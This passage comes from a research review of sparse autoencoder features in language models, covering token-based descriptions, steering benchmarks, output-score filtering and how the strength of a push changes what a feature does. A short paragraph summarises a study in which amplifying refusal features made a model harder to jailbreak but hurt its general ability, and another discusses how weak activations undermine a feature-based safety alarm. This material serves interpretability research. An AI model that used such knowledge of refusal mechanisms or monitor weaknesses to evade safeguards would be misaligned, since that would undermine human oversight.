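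So the two descriptions were similar in fewer than half of the pairs, but most of the others were still related. The boundary between "composition" and "different" is subjective, since one reader may see a connection that another misses. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of unrelated pairs (13%) runs from about 8% to 21%.

A bigger problem is that the comparison covered only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test. In Gemma's residual stream, each kind of description passed each test only about half the time, so this requirement excluded a large part of the dictionary. The excluded features include those with a bad label or a meaningless token list, and unrelated pairs are probably more common among them. The 41% therefore probably overstates how often the promoted tokens match the activating texts.

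The unrelated pairs also raise a doubt about the tests. If two descriptions with nothing obvious in common both passed both tests for the same feature, then either the feature does more than each description covers or the tests are easy to pass. Both are possible, because the input test needs only one activating word and the output test compares the feature with random ones, which are usually about something quite different.

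### Can promoted tokens reveal what activates a feature?

Researchers call a feature dead if it is never active in their sample of text. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of the features are dead, but the sample may be too small to catch them being active. Neuronpedia's sample has about 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, so a feature that is active once in ten million tokens would probably look dead.

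Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the promoted tokens of 1,850 dead features of Gemma 2 2B to search for texts that would activate those features. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the token descriptions, and the researchers built another 1,450 sequences from the listed tokens, including tokens the feature suppresses.

The search activated 85 MLP features (9.1%) and 491 residual stream features. The researchers report that those 491 are 62% of the residual stream features sampled, but they also say the sample was evenly split between the two types, which would make it 53%.

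One of these features, at layer 23, had a projected table full of words about games and players. It activated on a line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives, and steering with it made the model write about game tutorials and game balance. The promoted tokens led directly to this activating line, and the steering effect matches them too.

Most of the other successes are less informative. For 73% of the features that became active, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. Only 12% became active on a sentence that Gemini wrote. A lone token at the start of a text is an unusual context, and it could activate a feature for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning. Testing an equal number of random tokens would show how often this happens.

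Gemma's shared matrix may also cause some of the matches. A feature's encoder direction often resembles its decoder direction, so a feature whose decoder direction is close to a token's entry in that matrix may respond to the token for this reason alone. This would help explain why so few MLP features activated, since the output of an MLP block doesn't contain the token's own vector.

### What if the effect can't be put into words?

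Descriptions based on tokens are limited to what the vocabulary can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give positional features, which depend on where a token is in the text rather than which token it is, as an example of where such descriptions may fail. A positional feature might be active on the first few tokens of every text and affect the output, but no list of words would describe it. The same is probably true of a feature that makes sentences longer or more formal through small changes to hundreds of tokens.

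We can list the features that appear in a steered model's text instead of listing tokens. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy did this in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), using an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They steered with one feature at a time while the model wrote 896 texts of 32 tokens each. They then ran the texts through the model up to layer 12, averaged each SAE feature's activation, and subtracted its average for texts written without steering. The differences show how steering changed the content of the text, but not how later layers respond to steering, because all the measurements come from the same SAE at layer 12.

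One feature was active on months such as "January". Steering with it raised the activations of features for the number two, for the space before a number and for the digits of years. Looking more closely, the researchers found that the feature was active only on months that come after a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is likely to come next. They describe this example as cherry-picked, but it isn't the only one. Steering with a feature active on the word "say" raised the activation of a feature for "hello".

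This method can detect changes that appear several words into the text and so don't show up in a next-token table, but its lists can also mislead. The top entry on the month feature's list was a feature with no clear pattern that was active on 45% of tokens. Its average rose by 4.6, more than three times as much as the next one's. As with tokens, averaging favours features that rise in many places over those that rise a lot in a few. Each feature on the list also needs its own label, so mistakes in those labels carry over.

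Chalnev and colleagues also tested whether steering with a topic's feature makes the model write about that topic. GPT-4o mini rated the steered texts for coherence and for how well they met the goal, and the product of the two ratings was the score, from 0 to 1. Steering with the decoder direction of the London feature never scored above 0.006, and the model did not mention the city even when steered strongly.

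They then fitted a linear map to the measured effects of 50,000 steering vectors. The map predicts which features any steering vector will make more active in the text. A vector they built from the map to raise the London feature scored 0.54. Across nine goals, the average best score was 0.13 for decoder directions and 0.36 for vectors built from the map.

The result shows that a feature can be active on a topic even when steering along its decoder direction doesn't make the model mention that topic. A different London feature might have worked better, because an SAE can split a concept across several features.

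### Is the label wrong, or does the feature have two roles?

When the promoted tokens don't fit the label, the label may be wrong. Labels often are. In Llama's residual stream, top-context labels passed the input test for only 30% of features, even though that test checks what such labels are meant to describe. The main cause may not be that language models write labels badly, since EleutherAI, a research group, found that model-written descriptions of SAE features were similar to those written by people.

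A label can also be correct but too broad. The connection to the digits of years is obvious from the label "months that follow a day" but not from "months". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) proposes testing labels against sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. This could show that "months" is too broad, because "January was cold" fits the label but shouldn't activate the feature.

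But a better label doesn't necessarily predict the effect of steering. For the Llama neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also generated several candidate labels for each neuron and tested the one that best predicted its activations. These labels raised the pass rate on the input test from 85.6% to 89.8%. On the output test, the rate went from 36.9% to 39.0%, a change within the margin of error, and stayed well below the projected table's 45.8%. The improvement on the input test was small, so this is only modest evidence that the remaining gap has another cause.

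Earlier research also found that labels which predict a feature's activations can fail to predict its effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared several scores based on activating texts with an intervention score, based on the effects of changing the feature's activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the correlation was negative, so features that did well on the activation-based scores tended to do worse on the intervention score.

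Differences between layers could produce the negative correlation. A feature in an early layer may respond to a single word, which is easy to describe, but influence the output only through many later layers. A feature in a late layer may promote one obvious set of tokens but activate in contexts that are hard to summarise. If this is the reason, the correlation could disappear among features from the same layer. Bad labels alone would not produce a negative correlation, because a bad label should do badly on both kinds of score.

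Another reason to expect features that respond to one thing and promote another is that language models are trained to predict the next token, which usually differs from the current one. A feature that connects a situation with its likely continuation helps with this, as the war and month features do. Promoting the words that activated the feature would help mainly where the text repeats itself or stays close to its topic.

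The scores don't show exactly how common each explanation is. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field lacks standardised methods for evaluating descriptions. A forum post, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, compared labels written from activating texts with labels from another source, and both scored close to chance on three benchmarks. The post concludes that either the labels or the benchmarks are partly broken, and proposes sorting features into "input", "output", "cross" and "obscure" ones.

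In the hand comparison, 46 of the 59 pairs that weren't similar were still related. This suggests that when both descriptions are good, a mismatch usually means the feature has two related roles. Across a whole dictionary, bad labels and noisy token lists probably cause a larger share of the mismatches, because so many descriptions fail the tests.

Ordinary text can help explain why a single feature's label and promoted tokens differ. For the war feature, we could collect the positions where it is active and count how often "war" comes next, compared with similar sentences about business where the feature is inactive. We could then set its activation to zero at those positions and see whether the logit of "war" falls. If "war" often comes next and its logit depends on the feature, the label describes when the feature activates and the token list describes its effect. If neither is true, a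 bad label or a noisy list is more likely.

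## Do promoted tokens help to choose features that steer well?

Steering with a feature may not make the model write about the topic in the feature's label, as the London feature showed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features chosen by label with other ways of making a model include a concept in its answers, and the SAE features ranked near the bottom. Researchers have since argued over whether SAEs are bad at steering or people have been picking the wrong features. One proposal is to pick features by the tokens they promote.

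### How AxBench scores steering

AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features. It covers two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the researchers steer the model while it answers ten instructions from a general collection. A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, relating to the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of these grades, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. The researchers choose the steering strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

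The SAE method adds the decoder direction of the feature whose label supplied the concept. Its competitors include prompting, in which another language model writes an instruction to mention the concept. Difference-in-means steers with the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a direction by training, while LoRA and LoReFT train a small number of extra parameters. The methods that learn from examples get at most 144 texts per concept, half of them with the concept and half without. On the 9B model, the average scores were:

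| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature chosen with examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

For the last row, Wu and colleagues used the example texts to search the dictionary for the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This better evidence about what activates a feature made almost no difference to steering, although in many cases the search may have found the same feature that the label pointed to.

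### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues replied that SAEs steer well if one chooses features by their effect on the output. They defined two scores for each feature, both based on the top 20 tokens in its projected table.

The input score measures whether these tokens are also the ones that activate the feature. The token with the highest activation is selected from each of 20 to 100 texts in which the feature is strongly active. The score is the share of those selected tokens that appear among the projected 20. If 37 of 45 do, the score is 0.82.

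The output score measures whether steering makes the projected tokens likely. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once as usual and once with the feature pushed at a strength of s = 10. In each run, we find whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's prediction. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

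The rank factor hardly affects the output score. At most 1,000 tokens can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, so a token with that probability ranks 1,000th at worst, and its factor is at least 0.996 in Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. As we saw, the unsteered value also hardly matters on a neutral prompt. The output score is therefore practically the probability of the most likely projected token after strong steering. A score of 0.1 means that one of the 20 tokens has about a 10% chance of coming next.

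A low score can therefore mean that the push barely changes the prediction, or that it promotes tokens that aren't in the projected table. We saw that a hard enough push along any direction makes the model favour the tokens in that direction's projected table, so even a high score doesn't establish that a feature promotes them at strengths that leave the text readable. We need a steering experiment to test that.

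### Two kinds of feature

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and low input scores. In the layers between, both scores were low.

One of their examples is a feature at layer 8 of the 2B model whose top projected tokens are all forms of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When they steered the model with this feature as it continued "She saw a", weak steering changed nothing, medium steering gave a sentence about a teacher, and strong steering gave "school school school", with an occasional "primary school". The model was writing as if the previous word had been "primary".

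The other example is a layer 22 feature for "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Weak steering again changed nothing. At medium strength, the model wrote a readable sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it wrote "hair hair hair".

Steering with either feature eventually produces repetition, but only the "hair" feature has a useful range before that. The "primary" feature does affect the output, by promoting "school". A measured table might well list that word, but the output score counts only tokens from the projected table.

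A few features score high on both measures, and they tend to behave like "primary". A feature with "contact" at the top of its projected table made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and one for "missions" made it write "statement". Both words appear further down their feature's projected table, so they count towards the output score. To check for a pattern, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Steering with features that had an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that often accompany the feature's top projected token, regardless of output score. This finding rests on only 100 to 200 word pairs per model. Still, when a table contains both a word and its usual continuation, steering may produce the continuation without the topic.

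The pattern across layers may be partly specific to Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to embed and score tokens. This sharing can make an early feature's projected table list the tokens that the feature detects, which raises its input score. In a model with separate matrices, an early feature could detect "primary" just as reliably and have an input score near zero. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 and only residual stream features.

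Features in later layers can be harder to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which tries to predict from geometry how easily a feature steers, tested coefficients from 0 to 20 on features already screened for relevance to a task and some effect on the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of these features at layer 20 were too hard to steer within that range, compared with 46% at layer 36.

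### Does filtering by output score improve steering?

In their first test, Arad and colleagues steered with one feature at a time on 50 short, neutral openings. They let the model write up to 20 tokens and counted how often any of the feature's 20 projected tokens appeared. Without filtering, these tokens appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random did not raise the average. Some of the gain comes from the choice of layer, since features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8.

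The output score and the measure of success in this test count the same tokens, so a feature that produces "the lenses of the lenses" does well on both. The test shows that an effect on one prompt at one very large strength carries over to other prompts, usually at smaller strengths, but it can't show that the text is about the concept in the feature's label.

AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge looks for the labelled concept and never sees the projected tokens. The researchers ran it on the 9B model with increasingly strict filters:

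| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes its result as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. But filtering multiplied the score by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement, which is most of it at layer 31, was there before filtering.

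Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled different instructions or because language model judges are unstable. Their instructions did come from a different mix of sources, including a set of school maths problems for maths-related concepts, and their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They also averaged in a different order, which could matter more. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, another gets 0 and 2, and both get 1 for fluency. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three grades, so both answers score 0, and so does the feature. Arad and colleagues first average each grade over the answers, which gives 1, 1 and 1, and then take the harmonic mean, so the feature scores 1. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's rule, and it raises the score most when a model alternates between answering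 the question and talking about the concept. It's unclear how much of the gap this explains.

The change in set-up also undermines the comparison with other methods, whose scores all come from the original benchmark. At layer 31, the filtered SAE features score 0.470 against ReFT-r1's 0.401, and the paper ranks them first among methods that edit representations. But the unfiltered SAE score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 under the new set-up with the same features, and ReFT-r1's score might have risen too. At layer 20, the paper reports that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the best method's score, but this is relative to LoRA's 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored higher, at 0.630, and the filtered features reach 87% of that. Prompting scores far higher than all of these methods, at about 1.07.

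AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the average. The filter therefore identifies the concepts that this SAE can steer towards, but it doesn't help someone who needs one of the other concepts. It would help them only if the SAE had several candidate features for that concept.

*From Input to Output* (2026) takes the lost concepts into account. It describes an agent, a language model that runs its own tests, which interprets both what activates a feature and how the feature changes the output. A judge then estimates from these interpretations whether the feature will steer well. Filtering by the judge's estimate was compared with filtering by output score on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, plotting the average AxBench score against the share of concepts kept. Both filters used the same generated texts, so only the selection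 differed. The area under the curve was 30.5% larger for the judge's filter than for the output score, and the judge's filter had a 23.2% improvement over no filter. If both percentages refer to this area, filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering (1.232/1.305 ≈ 0.94).

This is consistent with the gains on the 9B model, because the area includes mild filters as well as strict ones, and the largest gain at layer 20 came from the strictest. But it makes the output score look less dependable than it did in the original results.

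### Does it matter which tokens the feature promotes?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found larger gains from the output score, and even larger ones from a measure that pays no attention to which tokens a feature promotes. They compared the model's next-token prediction with and without the feature amplified and asked only how much the probability of the top token changed:

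ΔC = −ln p(top token, steered) + ln p(top token, unsteered)

If the top token has a probability of 0.2 in the ordinary run and 0.8 in the steered run, ΔC is −1.39. The top token may differ between the two runs. The researchers selected features with a large change in either direction, because a feature with ΔC near zero probably has little effect on the output.

They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, with five different designs and six levels of sparsity. From each SAE they took 100 features with descriptions and scored the steering by AxBench's rules. The table gives the averages:

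| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in top-token probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Filtering by output score raised the average by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 on all three models, which is stronger evidence for the score than the original test gave. But the measure that ignores the tokens did even better. Much of the output score's value may therefore come from finding features with a strong effect of any kind, and less from the match with the projected table.

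The new measure's advantage over the output score is smaller than the paper says. The headline improvement of 52.52% is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The averages in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% over the output score. The new measure also did worse than the output score in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, once by a wide margin (0.143 against 0.389).

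The researchers sorted features into groups by the size of the change, tested how well the groups steered, and kept the best group for each SAE. Choosing the best group after seeing the results may also inflate the scores.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. Their interpretability score measured how well top-context labels predicted which new texts would activate the features, and did not use promoted tokens. They compared the interpretability and steering rankings of the 90 SAEs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. τ was 0.298, so ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 with about 50 active features per token) and vanished or reversed among those with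 520 or more.

When features were selected by ΔC, τ fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the best steering features. The data don't establish this, because the interpretability score was still an average over the whole SAE, while the steering score now came from only a few selected features. This mismatch alone could weaken the correlation, even if the better-described features within each SAE were also better at steering.

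### Can activations be enough after all?

Arad and colleagues conclude that activations are poor predictors of which features steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen steered well with a method that relies mainly on activations, and they argue that the labels had been the problem.

They replaced the model-written labels with tags that people had given to their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they predicted that a post has the tag if the feature is active on more than a certain share of its tokens. They then scored the predictions with a variant of the F1 score. If TP is the number of correctly predicted posts, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed posts, the score is

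F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

In the ordinary F1 score, w is 1, but here it depends on how common the tag is, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. With the chosen setting, w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts. Suppose 100 posts have the tag. A feature that is active on 60 of them and on 10 posts without the tag scores 0.46, the same as a feature that is active on only 30 of them and on no other posts. The method therefore favours features that are rarely active outside the topic.

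The researchers dropped rare tags, as well as features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They then steered the 9B Gemma 2 model at layers 17 and 32 by clamping the selected features. For several forums, the average AxBench score was about the same as the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in the original benchmark. They had tuned the method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the layer 17 results are a fair test of whether it generalises.

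Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. Even without it, the selected features steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so simpler labels can't fully explain their advantage.

These findings seem to conflict with the last row of the AxBench table, where choosing features by their activations did not help. This is probably because AxBench required a feature for each of 500 given concepts, including obscure ones, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches from a large pool. Their procedure selects concepts as much as features, as does filtering by output score. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on Neuronpedia labels, which suggests that the tags are easier targets. Matching the LoRA score isn't a direct comparison, because that score was measured on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting still scored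 higher than feature steering on the tags.

Steering scored nearly as well as prompting on including the concept, but lost points mostly on the rest of the answer. Asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model steered with a "China" feature recommended sights in Beijing, which earned 2 for the concept and 0 overall. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. The judge also makes mistakes, such as giving 0 for the concept when a "training" feature filled an answer with "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The researchers did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

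Another way to make better use of activations is to steer with many features at once. Some methods rank features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted output, then steer with the top 100 or more. This ranking can miss useful features because an SAE may split one concept across several features with similar decoder directions, only some of which are strongly active on the examples. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) therefore take fewer features from the top of the ranking and fill the remaining places with their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. They multiply each neighbour's coefficient by its similarity, so a coefficient of 5 becomes 3 at a cosine of 0.6.

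They applied this to four ranking methods on two older models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, and three tasks: conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge, sentiment, and toxicity. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (median about 1.2), so the order of the ranking matters only somewhat. The larger differences are between SAE steering and simpler vectors. For sentiment in Llama, the best SAE method succeeded 67% of the time, against 48% for the better of two methods without an SAE. For knowledge conflicts in Gemma, though, a simpler method was ahead by a fraction of a point. The comparison did not include prompting.

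### Training SAEs that are easier to steer with

One could also train an SAE so that a larger share of its features steer, rather than search for the few that do. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to the training loss, using Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards. The penalty made features more reproducible. When they trained the SAE three times from different random starting points, the share of usable features found in all three versions rose from under 2% to about 35%.

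They then sampled 300 features from an SAE with the penalty and 300 from one without. They had a language model describe each feature, and steered with each feature on three prompts at a fixed strength. Another model judged whether steering had moved the text closer to the description. It had in 57 of 900 texts (6.3%) without the penalty and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

The second sample is smaller because the researchers left out 115 of the 300 features, which had no valid description. They state that the improvement is conditional on this exclusion. If we count the missing texts as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance. The penalty also shrank the dictionary from 16,384 usable features to 1,699. At these rates, the ordinary SAE would contain far more features that steer successfully, although many could be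 near-duplicates. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary one of that size.

With the penalty, a feature's interpretability score also predicted its steering success slightly better. The correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still too weak to help much in choosing a feature.

### What steering does to the model's other abilities

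AxBench grades answers on whether they express the concept, stay on topic and read fluently, but not on whether they are right. In the version that Arad and colleagues used, the judge is told to assess only whether the text is related to the instruction, regardless of how informative it is. A fluent, relevant but wrong answer can get full marks, so a feature that makes the model worse at arithmetic could still rank among the best for steering.

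*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 study, found such damage after amplifying features that mediate refusal. The steering made the model harder to talk into unsafe answers, both in single-message attacks and in harder ones spread over several turns. But it also lowered the model's performance across several benchmarks, even on harmless inputs with no apparent connection to refusal. The study suggests that refusal features are more entangled with the model's general abilities than researchers had thought.

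The steering method may also be part of the cause, because a constant push adds a refusal signal even to a maths question. Neither the output score nor ΔC can detect this side effect, since both are based on a single prediction after a neutral prompt. Detecting it requires running the steered model on ordinary tasks and comparing its answers with those of the unsteered model.

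## Does the reading change with the strength of the push?

Most of the token lists so far describe a feature at one or two strengths. In ordinary text, an active feature ranges from just above zero to its maximum, and steering often pushes it far above that maximum. A description that fits one part of this range may be wrong for the rest.

### Weak activations

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, which make up a small share of its activity. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, criticises the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" for this reason. Its author estimated by eye, from the activation graph that Templeton and colleagues published, that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. The model used to rate the texts rated those at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge.

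One commenter replied that the size of an activation matters too, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, and proposed weighting each activation by its size. If a feature named for the bridge is active 90 times at strength 1 on unrelated text and 10 times at strength 9 on text about the bridge, the name fits 10% of the activations by count but 50% by weight.

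Which figure matters depends on how the feature is used. Someone who steers at ten times the maximum activation only needs the feature's name to fit its strong activations. The post contrasts this with an alarm that shuts the model down if a "code error" feature is active too often. Weak activations on correct code would cause false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them would miss some real errors.

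Weak activations are less of a problem for a projected table than for a label, because the direct effect boosts the same tokens at any activation, but boosts them less when the activation is weak. The indirect effect doesn't necessarily scale this way. For example, a later layer might respond to the bridge feature only when a feature for positive sentiment is also active. The list of boosted tokens at a weak activation would then depend on what else is in the text.

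### Natural and forced activation

Pushing a feature beyond its natural maximum puts the model in a state that no text in the sample produced. Training shaped the later layers to handle activations from real text, so their response to a feature at ten times its maximum is an extrapolation. That response may still be sensible, as it was when Claude claimed to be the bridge, but training did not ensure it.

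Forced activation differs from natural activation even when its strength is within the normal range. When a text activates a feature, much else in the residual stream also changes, whereas steering changes only one direction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two coordinates are equal in every text and the output depends only on the second. Across texts, the output rises one for one with the first coordinate, but pushing that coordinate alone doesn't change the output.

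To see how large this difference is, they used prompts with a known answer, such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak", on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far the residual stream vector at the last token points along a feature's decoder direction, and fitted a regression line to predict the answer's log-probability from that measurement. Then they steered along the same direction. For the features with the steepest lines, the regression predicted an effect about 130 to 400 times as large as steering produced, depending on the model.

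Part of this gap is noise, because the regressions compared small groups of similar prompts. In a simulation where the true slope equalled the steering effect, noise alone made the regression overestimate it by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. The rest is probably real. How the answer varies with a feature across ordinary texts is therefore a poor predictor of what a push will do.

Removing a feature stays closer to the natural range, since it only takes the activation from its normal value to zero. On the Turkey prompt, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Removing one feature raised this to 40.3%, so at its normal activation that feature was making the right answer less likely. Removing another feature, which a statistical method had ranked as the most important for the task, barely changed the probability, even though it altered the residual stream four times as much. Guo and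 colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

### A slope and a difference between two points

Query Lens uses the slope at the feature's natural activation to identify which logits would rise fastest if the activation increased slightly. A measured table instead gives the difference between the ordinary run and the clamped run, where the feature's activation levels may be far apart.

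The two agree if every logit changes linearly with the activation. Suppose instead that the logits of three tokens respond as follows. "Bridge" gains 1 for each unit of activation. "Soup" gains 3 for the first unit and then nothing, because a later layer saturates. "Hill" gains nothing until the activation reaches 4 and then 3 per unit, because a later neuron switches on. The table shows the result of each method when the feature's natural activation is 2, and the result of clamping on a text where the feature would otherwise be inactive.

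| Method | "bridge" | "soup" | "hill" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at an activation of 2 | 1 per unit | 0 | 0 | "bridge" |
| Difference between 0 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | "soup" |
| Clamp at 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | "soup" |
| Clamp at 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | "bridge" |
| Clamp at 10 | 10 | 3 | 18 | "hill" |

Each of these lists correctly shows what the feature promotes, but a reader who sees only one could conclude that the feature is about soup, bridges or hills, depending on the list.

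The clamping value does make some difference in real models. The table gives the output scores of Lee and colleagues for their measured tables, that is, the share of the 25 most promoted tokens that each list contains:

| Model | Clamp at 1 | Clamp at 5 | Clamp at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5.9% | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 13.6% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

The stronger clamp raises the number of tokens found from about 1.5 to about 2.4 out of 25 for Gemma and lowers it slightly for GPT-2. In the same comparison, the 95% confidence intervals for the projected tables were about ±1 point for Gemma and ±0.6 for GPT-2. If the measured tables are about as uncertain, the rise for Gemma is real, but the fall for GPT-2 could be chance.

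The two models may differ simply because their SAEs scale activations differently. Lee and colleagues made the target list by pushing until the prediction had changed by a fixed amount. If that takes an activation far above 10 in Gemma, a larger clamp gets closer to the target. In GPT-2, a clamp of 1 may already be close enough.

These scores may also understate how much the lists differ. Two lists that each contain two of the 25 target tokens get the same score even if they have no token in common. Counting the tokens shared by the lists at strengths 1 and 10 would measure the effect of strength directly.

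### A feature for disclaimers at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a much wider range of strengths and examined the text the model wrote. They asked Qwen3-1.7B introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones, such as how to change a tyre. They looked for features that were more active in the introspective answers and labelled each one based on the answers that activated it most. They called one feature "AI self-disclaimer" because many of those answers began with the model denying that it has thoughts or emotions.

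They then steered the model with this feature as it answered eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each question at every strength. An answer counted as a disclaimer if it contained a phrase such as "as an AI" or "language model". To check whether the text was still normal, they divided the number of different words in each answer by its total number of words and compared this ratio with that of unsteered answers. They called an answer lexically intact if the ratio was above 0.6 and no sequence of five words occurred twice.

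| Strength | Disclaimers | Word diversity (unsteered = 1) | Lexically intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 93% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| 1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

At a strength of 500, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell by more than half. A feature for disclaimers should raise that share, or at least not lower it, since the unsteered model already gives a disclaimer in most answers. The model also began to write like a contemplative philosopher, pondering "the nature of thought", and words typical of introspection rose from 0.6 to 15 per 100 words. On eight other introspective questions, where disclaimers were rarer, the share was also highest without steering, at 23%, and fell to 2% at 500.

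Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only one of the behaviours the direction can produce. The table supports this only in part, because most of the new voice appears in text that is already breaking down. Just 12 of the 96 answers at a strength of 500 were lexically intact, and most of the others started fluently and then repeated the same phrases. That strength is about 60% of the mean vector norm at the generated tokens, and fluency in the Eiffel Tower experiment collapsed at roughly half the typical norm.

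A push of 500 also seems to be far outside the feature's natural range. No feature's average activation was more than about 32 higher in the introspective answers that used philosophical vocabulary than in the practical ones. If the decoder directions have a length of about one, the push is more than 15 times that difference, although activations at single tokens can be much higher than the average.

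The original label may also have been poor. The researchers gave two independent runs of Claude Opus 4.7 the four answers that activated the feature most strongly, and asked each run to describe the feature without telling it where the texts came from. Both runs described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Under that label, a contemplative voice at strength 500 is unsurprising, and the sweep would be evidence that the feature does roughly what its best label predicts.

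In both runs, the description based on 12 texts steered at 500 added that the contemplative tone appeared regardless of topic, since it was present in text about recipes and car engines. The activating texts could not have shown this because they were all answers to introspective questions.

### Patterns in text are not lists of logits

The sweep counts word patterns in finished answers, so it doesn't show whether the feature's boosted-token table changes with strength. The table could stay the same while the answers change, because a token can lose probability even as its logit grows, if other tokens' logits grow faster. If the direction raises the logit of "AI" a little and those of "ponder" and "contemplation" a lot, disclaimers could remain under a weak push and disappear under a strong one.

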